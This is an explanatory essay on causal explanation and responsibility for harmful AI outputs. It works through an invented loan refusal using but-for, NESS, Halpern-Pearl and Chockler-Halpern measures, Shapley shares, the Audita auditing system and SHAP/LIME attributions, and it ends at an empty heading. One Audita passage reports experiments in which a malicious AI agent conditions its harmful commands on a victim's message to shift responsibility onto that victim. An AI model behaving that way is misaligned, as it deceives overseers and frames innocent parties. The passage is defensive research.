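# How causal explanations of AI outputs affect who is held responsible for harm

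## What do cause, explanation and responsibility mean when an AI output does harm?

Organisations now use AI systems in decisions about who gets a loan, how long a convicted person spends in prison and which patients need treatment. When one of those decisions does harm, people ask why the system produced the output it did and who should answer for the harm. The first question is about causes, and philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have developed fairly exact ways of asking about them. Responsibility, the subject of the second question, has several meanings that people often confuse. A causal explanation of an output is an account of what would have changed it, and it must be based on a model of how the output came about or on experiments with the system. Even an entirely correct explanation can leave open who deserves blame or who has to pay compensation.

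### An invented loan refusal

An invented case gives the ideas something to work on. A lender uses a scoring formula that it bought from a software company:

Score = 600 + 2 × (annual income in thousands) − 40 × (recorded missed payments)

The applicant earns 40 thousand a year, and her credit record shows two missed payments. She missed one of them, but the other is an error by the credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records and supplies them to lenders. Her score is therefore 600 + 80 − 80 = 600. The software company recommended that lenders approve anyone who scores 620 or more, but this lender raised the threshold to 650, so its system marked her application for refusal. A loan officer had the authority to override the refusal but did not.

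Real credit models use many more inputs and are often much harder to understand. This formula is deliberately simple so that anyone can check the arithmetic and see that any remaining difficulty in the case has another source.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables and a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. In the loan case, the number of recorded missed payments depends on how many payments the applicant actually missed and on the bureau's errors. The score depends on her income and on that number, and the refusal depends on the score, the threshold and what the officer does.

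These equations have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob setting determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything that depends on it follow, as when someone sets the flame to low by some outside means. To work out the result, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation alone. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob stays on high, because changing the flame affects only the variables that depend on it.

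A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Two examples are "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" and "if the applicant had earned 70 thousand, her score would have been 660 and the lender would have approved the loan". In the second example, only her income changes, while her record, the threshold and the officer's conduct stay as they were.

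Whoever builds the model also decides what to leave out. The grill model has no variable for oxygen and assumes there is enough of it. That omission is harmless for a grill, but omissions matter more when people are looking for someone to hold responsible. A model of the loan decision that starts from "recorded missed payments" leaves out the credit bureau, so nobody can use it to trace the decision to the bureau's mistake.

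Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom indicates about a disease, doing covers whether aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers whether the aspirin was what stopped it. Information from one level does not answer questions at the level above. Past sales records do not show what doubling a price would do, because buyers may react to the new price in ways they had no reason to before. Similarly, a drug trial does not show how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time.

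A scoring formula removes part of this difficulty, because anyone who has the formula can enter a different income and see the new score. But recalculating the score cannot show what the loan officer would have done with it.

### A general tendency and the cause of one refusal

"The model tends to refuse people with missed payments" and "the missed payments caused this refusal" are different claims, and evidence for the first can be far from enough to show the second. Another applicant earns 20 thousand and also has two missed payments, and the lender refuses him too. An auditor could correctly count him among the people with missed payments whom the lender refuses. But with a spotless record he would have scored 640, which is below 650, and would still have been refused.

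Philosophers draw the same distinction between general causal claims, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes", and claims about a particular case, such as "the drought caused the famine" (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, 2022). An actual cause is an event that caused the outcome in a particular case.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it had caused theirs (specific causation). Pfizer won. The court left general causation open only for the 80 mg dose, and it held that the women in the two test cases could not establish specific causation.

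In one of those test cases, Dawid and Musio describe a 55-year-old woman called Juanita. Before she starts on the drug, she can compare her risk of diabetes with it and without it, and good data on people like her can in principle supply both figures. Now suppose she has taken 80 mg a day for three years, has developed diabetes, and wants to know whether the drug caused it. She knows that she took the drug and that she has diabetes, so she is uncertain only about how the two are related.

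More trial data does not remove the uncertainty about whether a drug caused a particular patient's illness. Suppose 20 in every 100 people on a drug fall ill, against 10 in every 100 without it. If the drug never protects anybody, then 10 of those 20 would have fallen ill anyway, and the chance that the drug caused any one patient's illness is 50%. But the same figures also fit a drug that makes 20 people ill and protects 10 others who would otherwise have been ill, in which case it caused all 20 illnesses. We cannot tell from a trial which is true, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. Dawid and Musio call the range of possible values, here 50% to 100%, an interval of ambiguity. Knowing more about the mechanism can narrow it, though usually not to a single number.

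Courts usually use the but-for test to decide causation in a single case. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. According to Pearl, a claimant in a civil court has to show that the event was more likely than not such a cause. The result may depend on which alternative is compared with what happened. Juanita could compare her 80 mg of Lipitor with none or with 40 mg, and her three years with two.

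The test also gives the wrong answer in some cases. For example, a terminally ill patient dies from a morphine overdose caused by a clerical error. She would have died of the disease anyway, yet nearly everyone judges that the morphine killed her. Such cases have led researchers to refine the test. One result is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, a number for how much an event contributed to an outcome.

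The loan officer's case is also puzzling because the officer's contribution was a failure to act. Most people would say that a plant died because its owner did not water it. Some philosophers, including David Armstrong, deny that absences cause anything, because they hold that only positive events drive what happens. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré read "he did not pull the signal" as another way of describing what the man did do. The question matters for AI because the human near the end of the process often does harm by letting an output stand.

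### What people want from an explanation

A full causal model of the refusal would run from the applicant's employer to the lender's computer, which is more than people want from an explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. He found that people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. They also expect to hear one or two causes selected from many, and cognitive biases influence the selection.

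Both habits affect whom people hold responsible. "Why did the lender refuse her rather than approve her?" calls for an answer about her income and her record, while "Why does this lender ask for 650 rather than 620?" calls for one about the lender's managers. Both answers can be true of the same refusal, but a listener who hears only one will probably look for fault only in the applicant or only in the managers.

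### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show that "responsible" is ambiguous. As *Hart on Responsibility* recounts it, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night of the voyage, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to his job and the second to what he caused. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and distinguishes four senses of the word.

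| Sense | Plain question | What has to be true | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made this happen? | The actor was a cause, though perhaps neither the only one nor the main one | Did the officer's failure to override contribute to the refusal? |
| Role | Whose job was it? | A task or duty came with the actor's position | Whose job was it to check the credit record? |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | The actor was a cause, had a real choice, could have foreseen the result and fell short of a moral standard | Did the managers who raised the threshold show too little care for applicants? |
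| Legal | Who must pay or face punishment? | The facts meet the conditions of a particular legal rule | Does the credit bureau owe the applicant compensation? |

Porter and colleagues treat something as responsible for an outcome in the causal sense if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. For example, a match, dry straw and oxygen are together enough for a fire. Without the match, the other two are not enough, so the match counts as a cause. The straw counts for the same reason. Many things can pass this test, so a harm will usually have many causes.

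In the moral sense of responsibility, a person who chose freely and could have foreseen the result has to give reasons for what they did. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that others could expect of them. A manager may therefore owe the applicant a justification for the threshold of 650 but deserve no blame if that justification is good.

The conditions for legal responsibility depend on the rule being applied. For negligence, the most common basis for liability in English-speaking countries, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as the act.

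Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability. But *What's my role?* (2024) points out that an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having caused the harm, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) allows for moral responsibilities that come from social norms and do not always involve causation. Still, in most cases proof that someone was not a cause of the harm will clear them, while proof that they were is not enough to establish moral responsibility or liability.

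People find it hard to keep cause separate from blame. NHS England's guidance tells those who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers take it to imply blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, and they are surely right that investigators who cannot talk about causes will struggle to prevent future accidents.

### Who may bear it

Six kinds of party recur in cases where an AI output does harm:

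- The data supplier provides the records that go into the system. Here that is the credit bureau.
- The developer is the organisation that builds the system, here the software company.
- The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its decisions. A lender is one, and so is a court or a hospital.
- The human who decides can accept or reject the output, as the loan officer can.
- The user operates the system. Often this is the same person, but a clerk who types in applications uses the system without having any say over the result.
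- The affected person is the one whom the decision is about. She can bear some responsibility herself, since the applicant did miss one payment.

Real networks can be longer. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists those involved in a single car with automated driving: the driver, the manufacturer, separate suppliers of the digital systems and the machine learning, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The paper adds that bureaucracies and corporations made it hard to find a culprit long before AI did.

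When so many parties are involved, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object to her bearing the liability alone.

It helps to ask what each party is responsible for. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a doctor may be responsible for acting on an AI system's reading of a scan but have had no part in choosing how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it.

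The list of parties does not include the AI system. It can be a cause and have a task, but no legal system treats it as a person, and most philosophers deny that it is a moral agent. Even so, organisations sometimes present a system as objective and beyond anyone's control, which draws attention away from the people who chose to use it. A researcher who participated in the study reported in *No One to Blame* (2026) called this "accountability washing".

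A responsibility gap is an alleged situation in which an AI system does harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create such gaps because neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control them well enough to be fairly blamed. Other philosophers dispute this conclusion.

The applicant in the invented case can learn exactly how her income and record produced a score of 600. In which of the four senses can an explanation establish who is responsible?

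## How is each party's contribution to a harm calculated?

The obvious way to find out who contributed to the refusal is the but-for test, in which we undo one thing at a time and see whether the applicant would have got her loan.

If the credit bureau had correctly recorded one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored 600 + 80 − 40 = 640. The lender requires 650, so it would still have refused her. If the bureau had made the error but the lender had used the 620 threshold that the software company recommended, she would have scored 600 and still been refused. So neither the error nor the raised threshold is a but-for cause of the refusal. With neither the error nor the raised threshold, she would have scored 640 against a threshold of 620 and got the loan.

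The loan officer's failure to override does pass the test, since an override would have got the applicant the loan at any score. Her income also passes, because at 65 thousand she would have scored exactly 650. An investigator who relied on the but-for test alone would, strangely, blame the refusal on a passive officer and an applicant who earned too little, and would leave out both the false record and the managers who raised the threshold.

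The outcome was overdetermined, which means that two or more events were each enough to produce it. Given her income and the payment she did miss, she would have been rejected under the old threshold because of the error, and under the new threshold even with a correct record. The bureau and the managers can each blame the other, and each is right that she would have been rejected even without its own conduct.

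### Two repairs to the but-for test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an answer for tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. His NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set") uses the idea that Porter and colleagues illustrate with the match and the straw. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, by Sander Beckers, restates the test for causal models. A condition is a cause if three things hold:

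- The condition, the outcome and some set of further conditions all actually occurred.
- The condition and that set together guarantee the outcome, whatever values the remaining variables take.
- The set without the condition does not guarantee the outcome.

The bureau's error, combined with the applicant's income, the payment she really missed and the absence of an override, guarantees that she fails, because her score of 600 is below both thresholds. Without the error, the other conditions don't guarantee this, because she would score 640 and pass at 620. The error is therefore a cause. The raised threshold is a cause for a similar reason. At 650 she fails with or without the error, but at 620 she would have passed with a correct record.

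Beckers warns that this simple version works only where conditions act on the outcome directly, and can go wrong when influence passes through intermediate steps. Decisions involving AI nearly always have such steps, so this restriction matters for them. Beckers prefers a version that adds a counterfactual comparison.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test and allowed investigators to apply it in altered circumstances. Under their original definition, an investigator may ask whether the error would have mattered if the threshold had been 620. It would have, so the error is a cause. But if investigators may suppose any circumstances, they can make almost anything count as a cause, and critics found examples of this.

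Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule. An investigator may freeze other variables at the values they really had, but may not give them new ones. The modified definition has three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes the candidate cause, the outcome no longer happens.
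3. The candidate cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping it and sneezing.

The missing override passes the test with nothing frozen, as every but-for cause does. The error fails on its own, because correcting the record would not have won her the loan, whichever actual facts were frozen. But the error and the raised threshold pass together, so the pair is a cause and each is part of a cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

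In his forest fire example, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match are then jointly a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a but-for cause by itself. The original definition calls the match a cause in both situations.

The two repairs agree more than their wording suggests. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition and an earlier Halpern–Pearl definition give the same results, and those conditions held in every example that Halpern and Pearl had discussed. In the loan case, both repairs restore the bureau and the managers as causes.

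### Causes that never operated and actions that nobody took

In preemption, one cause produces the harm and a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Unlike in overdetermination, the backup never operates. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a lending example. A bank checks men's credit scores but rejects women without checking theirs. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her because she is a woman. The but-for test therefore counts neither her gender nor her credit as a cause of the rejection.

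The modified definition gets this right because of the freezing rule. Alice did not fail a credit check, since nobody ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause of the denial. Her credit is not a cause, because better credit would not get her the loan whichever facts we froze.

Omissions are easy to represent in a causal model. Suppose a worker enters a robot cell for maintenance without anyone first issuing the required halt command, and a machine starts up and strikes the worker. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, test their method for tracing accidents on this pattern. The model has a variable for whether anyone issued the halt. Its actual value is "no", and changing it to "yes" prevents the injury.

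But many other people also failed to issue a halt, including the factory's owner and any passers-by. Du and Chen deal with this by creating a variable only for an intervention that somebody had a duty to make. This is sensible, but it means that someone must judge who had that duty before calculating any contributions. The loan model relies on a similar judgement. It has a variable for the officer, who had the authority to override, but none for the lender's chief executive, who could presumably have intervened too.

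### The degree of responsibility

All these tests give a yes-or-no answer. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern introduce a measure that distinguishes a voter for the winner in an 11–0 election from one in a 6–5 election. They define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

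In the 6–5 election, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before a given vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. The loan case works out like this:

| Event | What else must change first | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bureau's error | The threshold goes back to 620 | 1 | 1/2 |
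| The raised threshold | The bureau corrects the record | 1 | 1/2 |
| The payment she really missed | The bureau corrects the record | 1 | 1/2 |
| The missing override | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Her income of 40 thousand | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern calculate each degree of responsibility separately, from how far the event was from making the difference, and don't divide a fixed total among the causes. The five numbers add up to 3½, and the degrees of the six voters on the winning side of the 6–5 election add up to 6. The bureau's 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that it bears half the responsibility or owes half the bill.

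Assigning shares requires a different calculation. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For the error, the threshold and the override, the calculation goes through the six possible orders of correcting them and, in each order, credits the correction that turns the refusal into an approval. The override gets the credit in four orders and the other two get it in one each, which gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These shares do add up to one, but they measure only causal influence, so they would be the same if the bureau had deliberately falsified the record.

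The officer has the highest degree of responsibility either way, but this is weak evidence of blame. Anyone who can reverse an output at the last step has degree 1 for every output they let through, good or bad. The officer may have had no way of knowing that the record was wrong, or may have had orders to override only in cases of fraud. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and the other actions open to them, though they think moral judgement requires both. They define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what the person believed or should have believed.

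The measure also gives each cause a lower degree of responsibility when there are more backups. If the lender had a further rule that would have excluded the applicant whatever her score, the degrees for the error and the raised threshold would each drop from 1/2 to 1/3. Engineers like this property. Chockler and Halpern point out that no component in a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome, because then no single failure can change it. But the property is awkward for allocating responsibility, because an organisation can lower the degree attached to one bad decision by adding more reasons to refuse people.

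### When does an outcome count as a harm?

The outcome considered so far has been the refusal, which is not always a harm. Refusing someone who could never have repaid may benefit them. Calling an outcome a harm requires comparing it with a baseline.

On the simplest account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. It applies the but-for test, so it has the same weakness. It implies that the bureau's error did not harm the applicant, because she would not have had the loan even without the error.

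*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces but-for causation with actual causation, which handles overdetermined cases. It also requires that the outcome leave the person below a default level of well-being, as well as worse off than in the alternative. The default can vary with context, and the definition takes it as given.

In the loan case, whether the refusal counts as a harm depends on the default, even when the causal facts are the same. Let an approval be worth 1 to the applicant and a refusal 0. If the default is 1, on the ground that someone with her true record should get a loan, then the refusal is a harm, and both the error and the raised threshold contributed to it. If the default is 0, on the ground that nobody owes anybody a loan, then nobody harmed her.

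Richens and colleagues object to this reliance on a default in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). In one of their cases, somebody shoots a soldier who would have died whatever an officer had done. The shooting counts as a harm only if the default is above the value of being dead, but they argue that the officer's action then counts as a harm too. They also describe a case where harms and benefits cancel out, and think every default gives the wrong answer there. Their own definition compares the outcome with what would have followed from a different action, not with a default. Under this definition, the officer did no harm.

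This is a fair criticism of defaults, but someone still has to choose which alternative action to compare with. For example, if a hospital's AI system misses a tumour that the radiologist it replaced would also have missed, using the system harmed the patient compared with a correct reading but made no difference compared with the old arrangement. The patient's lawyer and the hospital's lawyer can each choose a different comparison and calculate correctly.

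### Audita, an audit system for groups of AI agents

Most of this theory grew up on forest fires and small elections. Du and Chen's system, Audita, applies it to groups of AI agents and machines, for example a language model that plans the work in a factory, the robots that carry it out and a human supervisor. When something goes wrong, Audita works through four steps:

1. Signed records. Every agent has signed each message it sent, listed the earlier messages it was acting on and stated the effect it intended. The messages sit in a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.
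2. The production gate. Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the accident. This removes preempted causes.
3. Grading. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and gives each cause the grade 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of variables held frozen. Two commands that were each sufficient form one cause with two members, so each gets 1/2. A party receives the highest grade that any of its messages earned.
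4. Replay. It runs the incident again with the cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set margin.

The final report covers the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. Audita counts a party as culpable only if it broke a registered duty and its grade is above zero. Du and Chen offer this as evidence for courts and insurers and say it does not apportion legal liability. They also say the degrees "need not sum to one".

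The usual alternative is to give a language model the log and ask it who was at fault. Du and Chen cite Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs on which the best models used this way identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Their main experiment used a team of AI agents that solved school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers and a verifier. They planted faults and measured how far each method's allocation of responsibility was from the correct one, with lower numbers better:

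| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its record of duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with the answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita without the answers | 0.159 |

The third row shows that without the list of who was supposed to do what, Audita's causal analysis did no better than deleting one step at a time, so the improvement came from that list. In 95–98% of the bad outcomes, the cause was a solver that made the mistake together with an aggregator that had a duty to catch it. A method that names a single culprit cannot report this joint cause.

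Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents with structures taken from 42 public accident records. Audita's error was zero for every structure, while the language-model judges' error averaged about 0.3. On 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, but the judges assigned blame every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

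Audita's score of zero error shows only that the software works as designed, because the correct answers were computed the same way Audita computes its own, by combining Chockler and Halpern's measure with the registered duties. The score isn't evidence that a court, or anyone else, would divide responsibility that way. The main judge ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a model well behind current ones, so newer models may have closed some of the gap, but any judge that must name one culprit will fail on shared causes. On the Who&When logs, which can't be replayed, a cut-down version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly below the judges' 41–51%.

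Audita's guarantees assume that the system can be replayed exactly, that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Most commercially hosted models cannot be replayed exactly, so for them replay gives only statistical evidence. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift it onto anyone innocent.

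Even with all three in place, a malicious agent can make a victim's harmless message a cause of an accident. If the agent follows the policy "if the victim's message is there, issue the harmful command, and otherwise behave", the message becomes a genuine but-for cause. Du and Chen ran attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents and raised the victim's degree of responsibility to 1 in every one. Audita never classified the victim as culpable, because the victim had broken no duty, so a party can have a high degree of responsibility and still be completely innocent.

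### Does whoever draws the model choose the verdict?

All of these calculations depend on which variables the modeller includes, so a party with money at stake has an incentive to build the model itself. The loan case shows that a small change to the model could alter the calculated contributions.

Suppose the lender hires an expert who divides failing scores into those that fail even the recommended 620 and those that fail only the lender's own 650. The applicant's 600 is below 620. The new model refuses exactly the same people as the old one, but it adds a fact that an investigator can hold fixed, namely that hers was not a "650-only" failure. If the investigator holds that fixed and corrects the bureau's error, she is no longer refused. The error is now a cause by itself, with degree 1. The raised threshold has degree 0, because in this model she was refused for failing the 620 threshold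 and the increase to 650 played no part.

The bureau can hire its own expert, who separates applicants who would fail even with a correct record from those who fail only because of an error. With a correct record she would have scored 640, which is below 650, so the error was not the only reason she failed. Holding that fact fixed and restoring the old threshold again removes the refusal. The threshold now has degree 1 and the error has degree 0.

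| Model | Bureau's error | Raised threshold | Missing override |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison of score and threshold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The lender's expert | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The bureau's expert | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Halpern's 2015 paper has an example with the same structure, in which adding one variable removes the arsonist from the causes of the forest fire. He defends the result by arguing that the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) had already granted that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts, and wrote, "I view this as a feature of the definition." He thinks this rightly shifts the argument from the word "cause" to which model describes the world better, and that lawyers already argue this way.

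Halpern and his co-authors are more guarded elsewhere. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* concedes that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), ask modellers to justify their choices, but they admit that the principles for doing so need far more work before anyone uses causal models in applications. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats their remark that building a good model is more art than science.

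Halpern's defence works for the many disagreements about models that are factual. If the lender's model left out the bureau, for example, anyone could show that the bureau's records feed into the score. But the three loan models agree about every possible applicant, so testing inputs against outputs can't decide between them. Deciding would require looking inside the software, and a court could at least ask to see the code. This would establish whether the program checks for 620 first and records a separate reason for that failure, as the lender's expert described, or makes a single comparison with 650, in which case the expert invented the step.

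Another reply is to limit which combinations of values an investigator may suppose. Chockler and Halpern allow modellers to exclude unreasonable ones, and the lender's argument depends on a combination in which the system accepts a score of 640 although the threshold is 650. Excluding it brings the error's degree of responsibility back down to 1/2. But this does not help the bureau much, because the raised threshold's degree of responsibility stays at 0.

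The best answer to the objection is that the missing override has degree 1 in all three models (last column of the table). Whether something is a but-for cause depends only on which inputs lead to which outcomes, and the experts agree about that. The finding still depends on which alternatives are considered, since lowering the threshold to 600 instead of 620 would by itself have got her the loan. But once the parties have agreed on the alternatives, rewording the mechanism cannot change a but-for finding. The degrees of overdetermined causes are much less secure, and anyone who reports them ought to publish the model as well.

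Findings of culpability also depend on which duties are registered. Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, and the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8% of the incidents. They conclude that a verdict must be reported with the standard used to reach it.

### Can anyone calculate this for a real system?

Each party's contribution can be calculated for a case with a handful of variables. With more variables, the computation needed grows very quickly, because the modified definition requires searching through combinations of events to change and facts to hold fixed.

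*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. In the worst case it needs on the order of 3 to the power of a checks, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome. With 15 such variables, that is about 14 million checks. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, the method handled all 390 randomly generated test models, which had up to 15 variables, but it ran out of memory at 16. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so adding memory hardly helps. Audita's running time also doubles with each additional candidate cause, and it can handle only about eight candidates if the user wants an answer within a second.

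An exact search isn't feasible for a credit model with hundreds of inputs, so researchers estimate instead. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, tested which obstacles on a track caused a simulated self-driving car, steered by a neural network, to crash. They reran the simulation with different obstacles switched on or off, using estimated degrees of responsibility to choose which obstacles to try next. This is faster than trying every combination, but the resulting explanation is sometimes not optimal.

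Urbaniak and colleagues also use sampling. They draw many sets of frozen facts at random and average the results, rather than asking whether any one set reveals a cause. Their scores agreed with the exact verdicts in all ten of their checks on small models, and they applied the method to a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. They acknowledge that sampling can miss a cause that shows up only in rare combinations.

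The size of the computation may matter less for responsibility than it appears from these figures. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern expect models of harm to have few variables, and a dispute between a bureau, a lender and an officer has few. But Woydt and colleagues' method and Audita both need a complete model, and no algorithm supplies the equation for how a person decides. Suppose this loan officer routinely overrides refusals that miss the threshold by ten points or less. With a correct record the applicant would have scored 640, ten points short, and the officer would have approved her. The bureau's error then becomes a but-for cause, with degree 1, while the raised threshold's causal role does not change. Someone would have to question the officer and go through the lender's past overrides to find out whether the officer has this habit.

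## What does an explanation based on a model's inputs show about the cause of a decision?

The calculations in the previous section needed a causal model that included the bureau, the managers and the officer. A refused applicant rarely receives anything like that. She can usually hope only for an explanation calculated from the scoring model alone, using its inputs and output. Researchers call an explanation post-hoc when a separate method produces it afterwards for a model that people cannot simply read. Most post-hoc explanations are either feature attributions, which divide the score among the inputs, or counterfactual explanations, which give changes to the inputs that would have produced a different decision.

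### Dividing the score among the inputs

A feature attribution needs a baseline, which is a reference applicant for comparison. Suppose the lender picks someone with an income of 50 thousand and no missed payments, who scores 700. Our applicant scored 600, so the attribution has to explain a difference of 100 points. The Shapley value, which we used earlier to divide the refusal among three parties, can also divide these points between her two inputs. We replace the baseline's inputs with hers one at a time and again average each input's effect on the score over every order.

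If income goes first, the score falls from 700 to 680, and the two missed payments then take it to 600. If the missed payments go first, it falls to 620 and then to 600. Either way, income accounts for −20 and missed payments for −80, because this formula adds its terms together. In most machine-learning models the inputs interact, so an input's effect depends on the order and has to be averaged across orders. With hundreds of inputs there are far too many orders to try, so people use software called SHAP to estimate the values.

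*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of LIME, the other popular method. LIME generates a few hundred applicants close to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest applicants most heavily. The largest weights in that sum are the explanation. On the loan formula, LIME would find roughly 2 points per thousand of income and −40 per missed payment. These are rates, while the earlier −20 and −80 are amounts, so both methods can be right about the same formula even though their numbers differ.

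Even a single method gives different answers depending on which output it explains and which baseline it uses. These are all correct Shapley values for the same refusal:

| Output explained | Baseline | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Income 50, no missed payments | −20 | −80 |
| Decision (approve = 1, refuse = 0) | Income 50, no missed payments | 0 | −1 |
| Score | Income 65, two missed payments | −50 | 0 |

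In the second row, lowering the baseline's income to 40 leaves a score of 680, which still passes, while two missed payments lead to rejection at either income. The missed payments therefore receive all of the attribution. In the third row, the lender compares her with someone who has the same record and only just got a loan, so her income receives all of it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a small artificial dataset with two population groups. Switching the comparison from a person's own group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

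### Changing the inputs until the decision changes

An algorithm produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for inputs close to the applicant's that would have led to a different decision. For our applicant, one such input is an income of 65 thousand, which would have just reached the threshold.

Other answers are just as true. With no missed payments, she would have scored 680. With one missed payment and an income of 45 thousand, she would have scored exactly 650. She would look for a better-paid job after hearing the first answer, while the last might make her wonder why her record shows two missed payments at all.

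Income determines the outcome here, even though the second row of the table gave it a value of zero. The two results are consistent because an income of 50 thousand, the baseline value, would not have changed the outcome for her, but an income of 65 thousand would have.

### What neither explanation contains

Neither explanation mentions the bureau's error, the raised threshold or the loan officer. Half of the −80 points for missed payments come from a payment she didn't miss, but the formula uses the recorded number of missed payments, so neither explanation can show that the record is wrong. The attribution of the score leaves out the threshold, and the counterfactual explanation takes it as given. At the recommended threshold of 620, she would have needed an income of 50 thousand, so 15 thousand of her apparent 25 thousand shortfall comes from the managers' decision to raise the threshold.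 Neither method covers the officer's actions, because they came after the score.

When a lender's model refuses someone credit, an explanation based on the model's inputs contains only facts about the applicant. A reader trying to find out who is responsible will find only her income and her record. This matters a good deal where the law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

Bordt and colleagues point out that explanation methods can only work with the features in the data. If smoking caused a patient's disease but the data contain only features such as age and blood pressure, a method may pick out age instead.

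Still, an explanation can help someone find an error that it doesn't mention. If the lender tells the applicant that two missed payments lowered her score by 80 points, she is probably the only person involved who knows that she missed only one. She can catch the error only if the lender reports the recorded value as well as its effect, and only if the input is one she can check from memory.

### When an input moves the score but not the outcome

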